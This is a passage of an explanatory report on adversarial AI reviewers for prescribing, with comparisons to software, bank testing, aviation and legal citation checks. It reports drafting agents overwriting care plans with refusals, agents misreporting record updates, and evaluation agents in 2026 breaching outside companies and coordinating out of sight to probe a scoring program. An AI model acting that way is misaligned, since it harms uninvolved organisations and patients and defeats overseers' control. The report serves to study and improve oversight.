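| Pair | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
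|---|---|---|
| Two leading models (ρ = 0.56) | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One leading and one small model (ρ = 0.07) | 3.6% | 35% |

The mixed pair would miss slightly fewer errors, but someone would have to settle more than a third of the cases instead of about one in fifteen. A hospital with plenty of pharmacists might accept that for chemotherapy but not for every prescription. Hossain and colleagues report that a mix of leading and small models gave the most accurate majority vote, but this held on only one of two datasets. On the other, the three leading models alone scored 93.3 per cent and the mix scored 91.5 per cent.

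The case for separate evidence is still only an argument. Omar and colleagues tested no remedy, although their results suggest two simple ones. The reviewer could look up the drug in a different reference, or at least receive the search results in a different order. It could also check the patient's medicines against the pharmacy's records instead of the list that the drafter used. That could have revealed the missing warfarin, which rereading the same list would not. But separate sources will sometimes conflict for harmless reasons, and nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

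The reviewer could write its own recommendation from the record before seeing the draft, and the system would then compare the two. This should make the reviewer less likely to be swayed by a confident draft. The support for this is indirect: Ghafouri's judges caught fewer misreported values when they could also read the agent's reasoning. A fair test would give the same reviewer the same cases with the draft either first or last, and none of the clinical studies above did so. Hiding the draft also can't correct an error that both models learned in training, or one that is in the record they both read.

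The evidence for deterministic checks is stronger. A coded rule doesn't learn from the same text as the models, so it tends to fail on different cases. Ghafouri's judges and rule-based checker together caught 97 per cent of planted errors. But rules can still rely on the same evidence as the models, so a rule that looks for warfarin in an incomplete list will fail along with everything else that uses the list.

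A hospital can estimate the correlation (ρ) between two reviewers' misses before it pays for both. Suppose it plants 200 faults, each reviewer misses 40, and both miss the same 24. The joint-miss rate is then 12 per cent, so ρ is 0.5. As many of the planted faults as possible should be mistakes the hospital's drafter has actually made, because the reviewers will have to catch mistakes like those.

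## What happens after the reviewer objects

When a reviewer objects to a draft, somebody has to decide what this patient gets, usually within minutes. Somebody also has to correct the drafter, because the review loop doesn't change it.

Suppose the reviewer stops a trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole prescription for an 86-year-old on warfarin. A pharmacist rates the error's severity by the harm it could have caused, so a near miss counts as much as an injury. A named manager then decides whether to repair the fault, tolerate it for now or switch the function off. An engineer makes the correction, perhaps by adding a coded check for the two drugs, and someone else retests the system on the original case, on close variants and on patients for whom the combination is acceptable. The hospital keeps a permanent record of the case, its cause, the decision and the retest result.

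The record should include objections that clinicians rejected, because some will turn out to be right. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* recommends documenting every override and modification, as well as errors and injuries.

### A register of 31 failures

PharmMesh, an experimental system for reviewing patients' medicines, has an unusually detailed record of failures. *Complete escape register catalog* (Siegel, 2026), a supplement to a preprint, lists 31 failures from February and March 2026, with the cause and status of each.

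Six language-model agents work on every case. They tidy the patient's data, retrieve evidence, draft a care plan, audit it against regulatory rules, review it adversarially and coordinate the process. A pharmacist then receives the plan, rated green, yellow or red for urgency.

The developers tested their own system, running it 81 times on four invented cases: an 86-year-old with kidney disease and a urinary infection who takes warfarin and digoxin (a heart drug), a 68-year-old on warfarin and amiodarone, an 82-year-old with digoxin poisoning, and a 62-year-old whose lisinopril dose was being adjusted.

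| What happened to the failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed with a deterministic check that runs during use | 16 |
| Closed by repairing the evidence library or the way an agent reads data | 3 |
| Closed as a fault in the test cases | 2 |
| Open, or only partly repaired | 5 |
| Deferred | 3 |
| Rejected, or moved to another plan | 2 |

The supplement defines a failure as "closed" when a validated deterministic check prevents it from recurring. It counts 21 failures as closed, but by its own details only 16 meet that definition.

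The register has no column for severity, the person responsible or a deadline, so it doesn't rank serious failures above formatting faults. In one open failure, involving the 86-year-old, the system was allowed only three evidence searches and used them on other questions, so it never looked up how to adjust trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for failing kidneys.

### When the reviewer agreed

PharmMesh originally based its urgency rating on the adversarial reviewer, rating a patient green if the reviewer agreed with the care plan. The developers then improved the drafting, and in one run the plan for the 86-year-old was so good that the reviewer found nothing to challenge. The patient got a green rating despite taking two high-risk drugs and having test results more than 30 days old.

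The reviewer was judging the quality of the plan, but the pharmacist had to know how urgently the patient needed attention, and a patient can be in danger even when the plan is excellent.

The developers responded by setting a minimum rating. Before drafting starts, a coded check searches the patient's record for warfarin and digoxin, because small changes in the amount of either drug in the body can cause serious harm. It then applies these rules:

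| What the record contains | Lowest possible rating |
|---|---|
| Neither drug, or one of them with no warning sign | Green |
| Either drug, with a test result above the safe limit, a symptom of toxicity or an interacting medicine | Yellow |
| Either drug, with both a test result above the safe limit and a symptom of toxicity | Red |

The reviewer can raise the rating above this minimum but can't lower it. The rule for red mattered most for the 82-year-old, who had too much digoxin in his blood, low potassium, a slow pulse and yellow-tinted vision. The reviewer agreed with his care plan in 6 of 16 runs. The rate might be quite different for other patients, but even one such run shows that the reviewer's agreement doesn't establish that a plan is safe.

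The minimum covers only two drugs so far, with opioids and benzodiazepines still to come. The check also runs on the record before the draft exists, so it can't account for a medicine the draft adds. If the invented warfarin patient had an INR of 2.4 and took nothing that interacted with warfarin, her minimum would stay green while the drafter recommended the dangerous antibiotic. Running the check again with the proposed drug on her medication list would fix this second problem.

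The published specification is also inconsistent. Its pseudocode matches the rules above, but in its summary tables a patient is rated red only if they also take an interacting medicine. A hospital that copied the tables could set a minimum rating of only yellow for a patient with digoxin poisoning who takes no interacting medicines.

Siegel also calculated what the ratings would have been without the reviewer. In the final tests, the 68-year-old would have dropped from red to yellow and the 62-year-old from red to green, because no coded rule yet raised the rating for out-of-date test results. So the reviewer's objections were still useful, even though its agreement wasn't reliable. The full system rated all four patients red in those tests, so the tests don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

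A reviewer's silence needs as much caution as its agreement, because the reviewer may have crashed, run out of time or written its verdict in a form that the software couldn't read. Under PharmMesh's published rules, a verdict that matches none of the expected ones defaults to green. If the reviewer both agrees with the plan and calls for a safety stop, another rule deletes the safety stop from the result and keeps the original text in a log. For a patient on neither warfarin nor digoxin, that deletion could turn a genuine alarm into a green rating.

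Sending both kinds of report to a pharmacist would be safer. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends an explicit "failed" status, followed by human review, whenever a system can't repair missing, contradictory or out-of-date results by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly argues that people should be able to detect a clinical agent's failures and recover from them.

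### The refusal that replaced a care plan

Even a justified objection can do damage if the software mishandles the revision. In one PharmMesh run, the software misclassified technical messages in the regulatory audit as clinical violations and sent the 86-year-old's approved plan back for changes. The drafting agent had nothing to correct, so it wrote a 4,821-character refusal, which the software saved over the 91,479-character plan.

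Something similar happened in the 68-year-old's case. The drafting agent wrote a 6,080-character analysis of the revision request instead of a new plan, and this analysis replaced a draft of about 67,000 characters. Every later agent worked from the wrong document.

*MDIA* (2026) describes a related fault in another multi-agent medical system. When the developers added a safety reviewer, its output replaced the case file that later agents needed, and the system's test results got worse. Adding a reviewer can therefore make advice less safe even if every objection is correct.

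PharmMesh now filters out the technical messages and cancels any revision request that lists no violations. It also rejects any revision less than half as long as the previous draft and restores that draft. Length is a crude test, because a long refusal would pass and a sensible short plan might fail. The restored draft may also still contain the fault that prompted the revision, so the system should mark it as unresolved.

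The length check has never had to stop a bad revision. The developers installed it after both incidents, and it didn't activate in any of the 81 recorded runs. They confirmed by reading the code that it should work, but feeding one of the old refusals back into the system would have been a better test and easy to do.

### Retesting the repair

A repair has no effect until the system uses it. PharmMesh's agents gave one patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another, so the developers wrote a function to calculate age from the date of birth. At first, no agent used the function.

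Later changes can also undo a repair. While reorganising PharmMesh's code, the developers accidentally removed a safety check for warfarin combined with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the same pair as in the invented case. They restored it and added a broader check, which requires the final plan to contain wording such as "drug interaction" whenever a patient takes two or more medicines. The broader check only confirms that the plan mentions the subject, so a plan that wrongly said "no drug interaction" would pass.

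In another case, a coded check corrected the quotations in the 82-year-old's plan, but the drafting agent then introduced five new quotation errors while revising the plan for other reasons. The check caught them because it ran again after every revision.

Software engineers guard against such relapses with regression testing, in which they turn each past failure into a test and rerun it after every change. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, proposes the same for red-team findings, which he says teams often use only once. Experts would write the traps and scoring rules in advance, and a program would apply them to each new version of a system.

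Some of these tests don't need a judge's opinion. If an agent claims to have updated a record but the log contains no such action, that proves the failure. Bousetouane reports finding this fault in agents built on leading models, in a study of 23,500 agent turns in finance, healthcare and programming. He is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing software, so he has an interest in the method's success.

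Siegel's evidence that PharmMesh's repairs work comes from the same four patients used to develop them. The repairs need to pass those cases again, but passing is weak evidence that they would work for a new patient. The testing was also less complete than it first appears. One table shows the final safety audit covering all 81 of 81 runs, while another shows it covering none of the 8 runs in the first set of validation tests, 14 of the 23 in the second and all 11 in the third.

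According to the supplement, PharmMesh's register never loses an entry, but two current entries reuse the numbers of withdrawn proposals. If each number stayed with its original finding, a later reader could see what the team considered and why it changed its mind.

### Who may overrule the reviewer

The drafter should not be able to dismiss an objection to its own work. A judge model could reasonably dismiss one that the record plainly contradicts, for example if the reviewer relied on a warfarin prescription that ended last year. A serious objection that the judge can't settle should go to a clinician with the authority to change the prescription.

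That clinician needs to see the disputed action, the evidence and any remaining disagreement, not just a final rating. Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument about teams of medical agents.

A clinician who overrules a serious objection should record a reason, such as "INR test booked for Thursday". Requiring a reason for every minor warning would add to alert fatigue and probably produce many meaningless entries. If pharmacists keep rejecting the same objection, the hospital should find out whether the reviewer or the pharmacists are wrong.

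Coded rules can also be wrong. Digoxin in the record may trigger a rule even though the patient has stopped taking it. PharmMesh's test records didn't state whether each medicine was current, so the developers couldn't test for that mistake. No agent should be able to lower a minimum rating, but a pharmacist should be able to after confirming that the patient no longer takes the drug.

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study across 16 specialties in which pharmacists working with a language model were about 1.5 times as good at detecting serious harm as pharmacists working alone. That result doesn't settle who should have the final say when the pharmacist and the model disagree. If the pharmacist has it, someone can at least examine the patient or phone a relative before deciding.

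### Findings without an owner

Before September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a red team that tried to get weapons and imitation bombs past airport security. The FAA set the rules and tested compliance, but the airlines ran the checkpoints and usually hired contractors to staff them. When the red team found a weakness, the people who had to correct it therefore didn't work for the FAA.

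The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners' Performance* (2000) that screeners missed 13 per cent of dangerous objects in the FAA's routine tests in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987. Detection continued to decline in the 1990s as the tests became more realistic. The auditors blamed high staff turnover, low pay and too little attention to the difficulty of the work, problems that more tests alone wouldn't have fixed.

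Bogdan Dzakovic, who had led red-team missions, filed a whistleblower complaint after the September 11 attacks. In 2003 the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles such complaints, announced that an investigation had confirmed that gross mismanagement of the red team had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Dzakovic also told the 9/11 Commission that his team had breached security up to 90 per cent of the time and that the FAA had failed to act on its findings.

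Better follow-up might not have stopped the hijackers, because the rules allowed passengers to carry short knives. But the FAA had paid for years of warnings without making sure anyone acted on them. A hospital can avoid this by giving each serious finding a named owner, a budget and a deadline, and by reporting overdue repairs to someone senior enough to switch the system off.

### Limits on what testers may reach

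A red team's authorisation covers particular systems, actions and dates. In 2026, AI agents under test went beyond those limits and reached computers belonging to organisations that had not agreed to take part.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

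Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. It said the breaches happened because staff had set up the evaluations incorrectly. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

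OpenAI and Anthropic could authorise attacks on their own test systems, but not on anyone else's. The test environment has to make the forbidden systems unreachable, and someone has to watch the agents and be able to stop them, because an agent told to stay within scope may still misunderstand its surroundings or pursue its goal in an unexpected way.

For a hospital, this means testing on a separate copy of the system with invented patients and no connection to live prescribing or messaging. Otherwise, if an agent gets a chatbot to order a dangerous drug, the order could go through for a real person.

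### Advising, blocking and the law

A hospital that wants its reviewer to block prescriptions, not just comment on them, also has to consider medical-device law. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some advisory software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must work from medical information rather than analyse images or signals, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

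The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on these tools on 6 January 2026. It now generally doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, say the update relaxes key requirements and argue that safety research must keep pace with the spread of these tools.

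A reviewer that showed a doctor its objection, the patient's INR and the relevant page of a drug reference could plausibly qualify for the exclusion. One that cancelled the prescription by itself probably couldn't, because it would be acting instead of supporting the doctor's decision. A system that advises patients directly doesn't qualify, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

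European law is stricter about advice. Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, medical-device software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. It is in class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed warfarin interaction can kill, so a literal reading of the rule could put even a reviewer that only gives advice in class III. Software that controls another device, such as a drug pump, normally takes at least that device's class.

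Devices in these classes need approval from an independent body, and AI systems subject to that requirement generally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for such products are due to apply from August 2028, after a delay agreed this year. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. A reviewer that blocked a prescription and gave clinicians no way to release it would be hard to reconcile with those duties.

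## Adversarial review in software, finance, aviation and law

Using a reviewer takes time or money on every case, and most cases contain no error. Review is therefore worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in the few faulty cases outweighs the time and money spent on all the others. Hospitals, software companies, banks, airlines and law firms can all apply this test, but their numbers differ widely.

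### A test for whether review pays

Averaged over all cases, review is worth having if

πsrH > (1 − π)fC + K

Here π is the prevalence of errors, s is the reviewer's sensitivity, f is its false-alarm rate, r is the share of true objections that lead to a correction, and H is the average harm that a correction averts. C is the cost of one false alarm, and K is the cost of reviewing one case, whether or not the reviewer objects. The left side is the average harm averted per case, and the right side is the average cost per case.

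The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital uses the same reviewer for two jobs, checking prescriptions and checking advice on minor illnesses.

| | Prescriptions | Minor illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of errors (π) | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (s) | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 10% | 10% |
| True objections that lead to a correction (r) | 50% | 20% |
| Harm averted by a correction (H) | $1,000 | $200 |
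| Cost of a false alarm (C) | $15 | $15 |
| Cost of reviewing a case (K) | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| **Average harm averted per case** | **$8.00** | **$0.64** |
| **Average cost per case** | **$1.67** | **$1.67** |

The reviewer passes the test on prescriptions and fails it on minor illnesses, although it is equally accurate on both. Even if doctors acted on only 20 per cent of its correct objections to prescriptions, the reviewer would avert $3.20 of harm per case and still pass.

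Many people will dislike putting a price on an injury, but they can instead calculate how large H must be for the reviewer to pay for itself. For prescriptions, the average correction must avert more than about $209 of harm. A hospital may find it easier to judge whether a typical drug error does more harm than that.

C has to include a nurse's time and any harm from withdrawing correct advice. If the hospital already has a deterministic check for drug interactions, π and s should count only the errors that get past it. Otherwise the reviewer gets credit for errors that the existing check would have caught.

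### A coder, a reviewer and a critic

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tests a software review protocol with three AI agents. A coding agent writes a program, a reviewer lists its faults, and a critic checks the review for false findings and missed bugs. The reviewer and critic can exchange comments for up to five rounds, during which no agent may change the code. The coding agent then revises the program and a new review begins. The process ends when the reviewer and critic immediately agree that they have found no faults.

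The first test used 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which runs each finished program against hidden tests. Every agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
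| MARS (three reviewers and an agent that combines their reviews) | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

(The paper's text gives MARS a higher score in one place, but the five-point gap it reports matches the table.)

The gap between Adversarial Review and MARS is only about five problems, so luck could explain much of it. Some of the gap may also come from extra attempts. The coding agent revised its program only once in the setups with one or two reviewers, and MARS stopped after two rounds, but Adversarial Review could continue until the reviewer and critic were satisfied. The experiment has no control group that gets the same number of attempts without a critic.

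On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, the protocol solved 75.2 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for MARS and 71.6 per cent for the coding agent without review. The protocol solved 18 more problems than the agent alone but processed about 4.5 times as much text, and model companies charge by the amount of text processed.

Two of those problems show how the critic can help or hurt. In the first, a plotting program lost its label settings whenever a user cleared a chart. The agents without a critic restored the settings after the program had erased them, and their repairs failed the hidden tests. The critic noticed that the reviewer was making the same mistake, and the coding agent then removed the step that erased the settings. The second problem was to add one option to a function that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user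 called a separate reading function, the critic didn't object that this was outside the task, and the coding agent changed working code. Its repair failed, while the version without review passed. A clinical reviewer could do similar damage by asking about a remote possibility until the drafter ordered a test the patient didn't need.

### False consensus

The protocol did worst when the agents had to write a review instead of a program. Qiu and Gill tested it on 100 proposed code changes from SWE-PRBench, where another model compares the agents' comments with those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review scored an F1 of 0.457, the lowest of the four methods, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer.

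In one case, the reviewer found a real bug and added two or three tentative concerns. The critic confirmed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The judge classified three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the critic raised a genuine concern about code the reviewer had approved. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic withdrew its concern, and the final review omitted the bug.

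Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning agreement between agents without enough evidence. It is dangerous because it looks like confirmation by two independent reviewers. The agents also shared a model, so their errors were probably correlated before the discussion began.

The researchers changed the instructions so that the critic had to choose one of three verdicts. It could agree with the finding, disagree by citing code that contradicted it, or raise a concern that it couldn't support with code. When the critic raised such a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed the bug or ruled it out. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of any method.

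This result probably overstates the benefit of the new instructions, because Qiu and Gill wrote them after studying failures on the same benchmark and didn't revise the other methods' prompts in the same way. The critic can also still agree without citing anything, so the rule does less to stop it from confirming weak findings than to stop it from giving in too easily. But a clinical reviewer could adopt the rule with little effort. A critic who doubted the warfarin objection would have to point to a line in the record, such as a note that the patient had stopped taking the drug.

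In software, a test can settle an argument, which is mostly not possible in medicine, where a doctor can't give an 86-year-old the antibiotic to see whether she bleeds. If a reviewer claims that a function fails on an empty list, the coding agent can run it on one. A false objection then takes only a few seconds of computing to rule out, so C is small. A failing test is also hard to dismiss, which should raise r. Qiu and Gill used the hidden tests to score finished work, so they didn't measure how much a reviewer would gain from attaching a test to each objection. A program can also pass all its tests and still be broken if none of them covers the faulty part.

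### Attacking a bank for twelve weeks

Financial regulators use simulated attacks to test whole institutions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure.

An outside intelligence firm first spends about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and may also deceive its staff. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the employees who defend its computers aren't told, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the later stages of the attack.

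Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together and discuss what else the testers could have tried. They may also try some of those alternatives on the live systems, an exercise called purple teaming. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. Officials from a public authority follow the test throughout.

Unlike an ordinary penetration test, a threat-led test covers the people and procedures around a system, which Majumdar and colleagues say AI red teams tend to leave out. It also costs far more. On its compliance page *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, the company BAUER GROUP estimates that a test, repeated every three years, typically takes 9 to 14 months and costs €150,000 to €500,000. These are one company's estimates, but a bank clearly can't examine each payment with a test of this length and cost.

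Testing live systems can crash them or destroy data. A hospital shouldn't take that risk, but it could copy the secrecy by putting invented patients with planted errors into the pharmacists' ordinary queue, with someone ready to intercept the orders. The pharmacists would respond more realistically than in an announced test. However, threat-led tests look for ways to break into a bank, so their success is no evidence that the same method finds bad medical advice.

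### Effective challenge

US bank regulators use a separate concept, "effective challenge", for the statistical models that banks use to estimate risks, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. The challengers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

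An AI reviewer may have the expertise, but correlated errors can undermine its independence. It has no standing unless the hospital gives it some, for instance by requiring a pharmacist to answer its serious objections. Standing affects r in the cost test, and coaching may have raised r at Penda's clinics in Nairobi.

The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid their loans, so it can discover that its model was too optimistic even if every challenger approved it. A hospital could check its reviewer the same way, by following up both the drafts the reviewer passed and the objections that doctors rejected.

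Effective challenge applies to a model from design through use and doesn't involve reviewing each loan. The current guidance, dated 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that used one language model to check another would have to choose its own controls. The consultancy note *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (CRA, 2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such systems.

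### Finding the most likely way to fail

Aviation engineers have worked on how to find failures that might really happen, a problem red teams in medicine also face. A determined attacker can nearly always make a system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No self-driving car could avoid that collision, so finding it teaches the designers little. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

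The method needs a simulator. At each time step t, the simulation is in a state sₜ, which includes the positions of the aircraft, and a disturbance xₜ occurs, such as a change in the wind or an unexpected manoeuvre. The engineers supply a model of how likely each disturbance is in each state, p(xₜ | sₜ). E is the set of states that count as failures. Over n steps, the search chooses the disturbances that

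maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E

Suppose a simulation has three steps. In one failure, a pilot takes an action that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other two steps are ordinary events with a probability of 0.9 each, so the sequence has a probability of 0.000081. In another, three mild disturbances happen in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, so the sequence has a probability of 0.001. The search ranks the second failure higher because it is about 12 times as likely.

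A learning program finds such sequences by trial and error. It receives these rewards:

- at each step before the end, log p(xₜ | sₜ), so that unlikely disturbances cost more than likely ones
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the run ended in failure
- at the end, a penalty if the run ended safely, which grows with the distance from failure

The sequence with the highest sum of log probabilities is also the one with the highest product of probabilities. The program uses the final penalty to identify which safe runs came closest to a collision, so it can search near them before it has found any failures.

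Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The testers couldn't see inside the software, so they controlled the random numbers that drove the simulation and watched the results. They reported the failures to the developers while ACAS X was still being developed. A second version of the method searched for situations where ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, didn't. A hospital could use the same kind of comparison before replacing its chatbot's model.

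ACAS X is rather like an adversarial reviewer, since it monitors one flight at a time and interrupts when it predicts harm. Its designers also worried about false alarms. Lee and colleagues say they expected TCAS to produce many more nuisance alerts as air traffic grew. Adaptive stress testing is therefore an example of engineers red-teaming a reviewer before anyone relies on it.

To apply the method to a hospital chatbot, engineers would need probabilities for events in a consultation. They might use the hospital's records to estimate how often patients forget to mention a drug, how often a medication list is out of date, and how often a blood result arrives late. They would then search for the most likely combination of these events that leads to unsafe advice. This would avoid many of the implausible tests that Chang, Hsieh and colleagues criticised, but only if the probabilities were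 roughly right. Patients' messages are much harder to model than encounters between aircraft, for which aviation engineers have models.

Even a good search doesn't measure how often a system fails, because many less likely sequences can together pose a larger risk than the most likely one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that a search that finds nothing doesn't guarantee safety either. The review also reports that researchers have extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models. This is evidence that the method can be applied to other kinds of system, but there is not yet evidence that it makes clinical review safer.

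### Invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with these invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) puts his count at about 712 in December 2025. By October 2026 it had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor. The database includes only cases where a court noticed the problem, so it can't show how many false citations courts missed.

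One court, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, told lawyers to make sure that the cases they cite exist and that their citations represent those cases fairly. Searching a complete database can settle whether a case exists, and searching the decision's text can settle whether it contains a quotation. But someone has to read the decision, and perhaps argue about it, to decide whether it supports the lawyer's claim.

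*United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, shows why checking that cited cases exist isn't enough. Every case the defence lawyer cited was real, but Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that his briefs contained three quotations that didn't appear in their sources and misrepresented two of the court's earlier rulings. The court removed him from the case and decided he shouldn't be paid for the appeal.

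In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer improved his brief with ChatGPT and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, 21 invented quotations still reached the court, which fined him $10,000. Mixon, a lawyer who works for that court, concludes that AI can't verify AI. One case doesn't prove that, but a chatbot without a case database is badly equipped to check citations. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models on memory alone, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering the right citation.

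Law also has human adversaries, who have a strong incentive to look for faults in each other's filings. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed that a government lawyer's filing contained invented quotations and misrepresented earlier rulings, and the court confirmed it. But in *Noland* the opposing lawyers missed the invented quotations, and the court refused to award them any of the sanctions money, partly because they hadn't raised the problem.

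### How well AI reviewers check citations

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) planted errors in about 2,750 real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Fourteen versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each received the lawyer's paragraph and the text of the cited source. The models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the errors when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, but when the case was right and the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs.

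The models often accepted a wrong page because it was about the right dispute. In one example, a lawyer cited a case about a failed casino for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number to that of a passage about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something it didn't. GPT-5 made this kind of claim about roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted.

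An ordinary text search, without a language model, could have flagged many of these errors. Where the lawyer's text contained a quotation and GPT-5 failed to notice that the cited page was wrong, the quoted words were absent from that page 92 per cent of the time. A text search would also raise some false alarms when a lawyer had shortened a quotation or a scanner had misread a word.

Verma then told the models to check for quoted words and to reject a page that was merely on the right topic. The table gives three of the results for court opinions.

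| Model | Wrong pages caught: first prompt | Wrong pages caught: stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged: first prompt | Correct citations flagged: stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more sceptical but not more selective. That seems too harsh, because the gap between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate widened for 13 of the 14 versions on opinions and 11 of the 14 on briefs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception on both. A law firm's choice would depend on the cost test. If 2 per cent of page references were wrong, about one in six of Claude's objections under the stricter prompt would be justified, compared with one in 24 of Gemini's.

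Three legal analysts checked a small sample of the planted errors and agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time. Some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim by chance, so the models may be slightly better than their scores. Newer models may also do better.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave AI reviewers tools to search for cases. They planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022 and added false case summaries generated by language models. On the 390 test excerpts, an agent built on GPT-5 caught 84.4 per cent of the errors, up from 58.2 per cent without tools, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors, 62.8 per cent, but 76.1 per cent of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would probably be lower for a careful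 firm's briefs, because about a quarter of the citations in the whole collection were faulty.

The GPT-5 agent caught 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page numbers. The difference arose partly because about a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which are often available only in commercial databases.

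Missing records also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, couldn't find. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of them as false, while the GPT-5 agent often searched elsewhere and flagged 25 per cent.

The agents also found more than ten citation errors that the original lawyers had made, so they can be useful on real documents. But neither study measured how often lawyers would act on the objections, so r is unknown. The studies also didn't test the hardest kind of disagreement. Lawyers often argue by analogy, and two competent lawyers can read the same page and disagree about whether its reasoning extends to a new case. A judge has to resolve that disagreement, even if a reviewer can point it out.

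### How the fields compare

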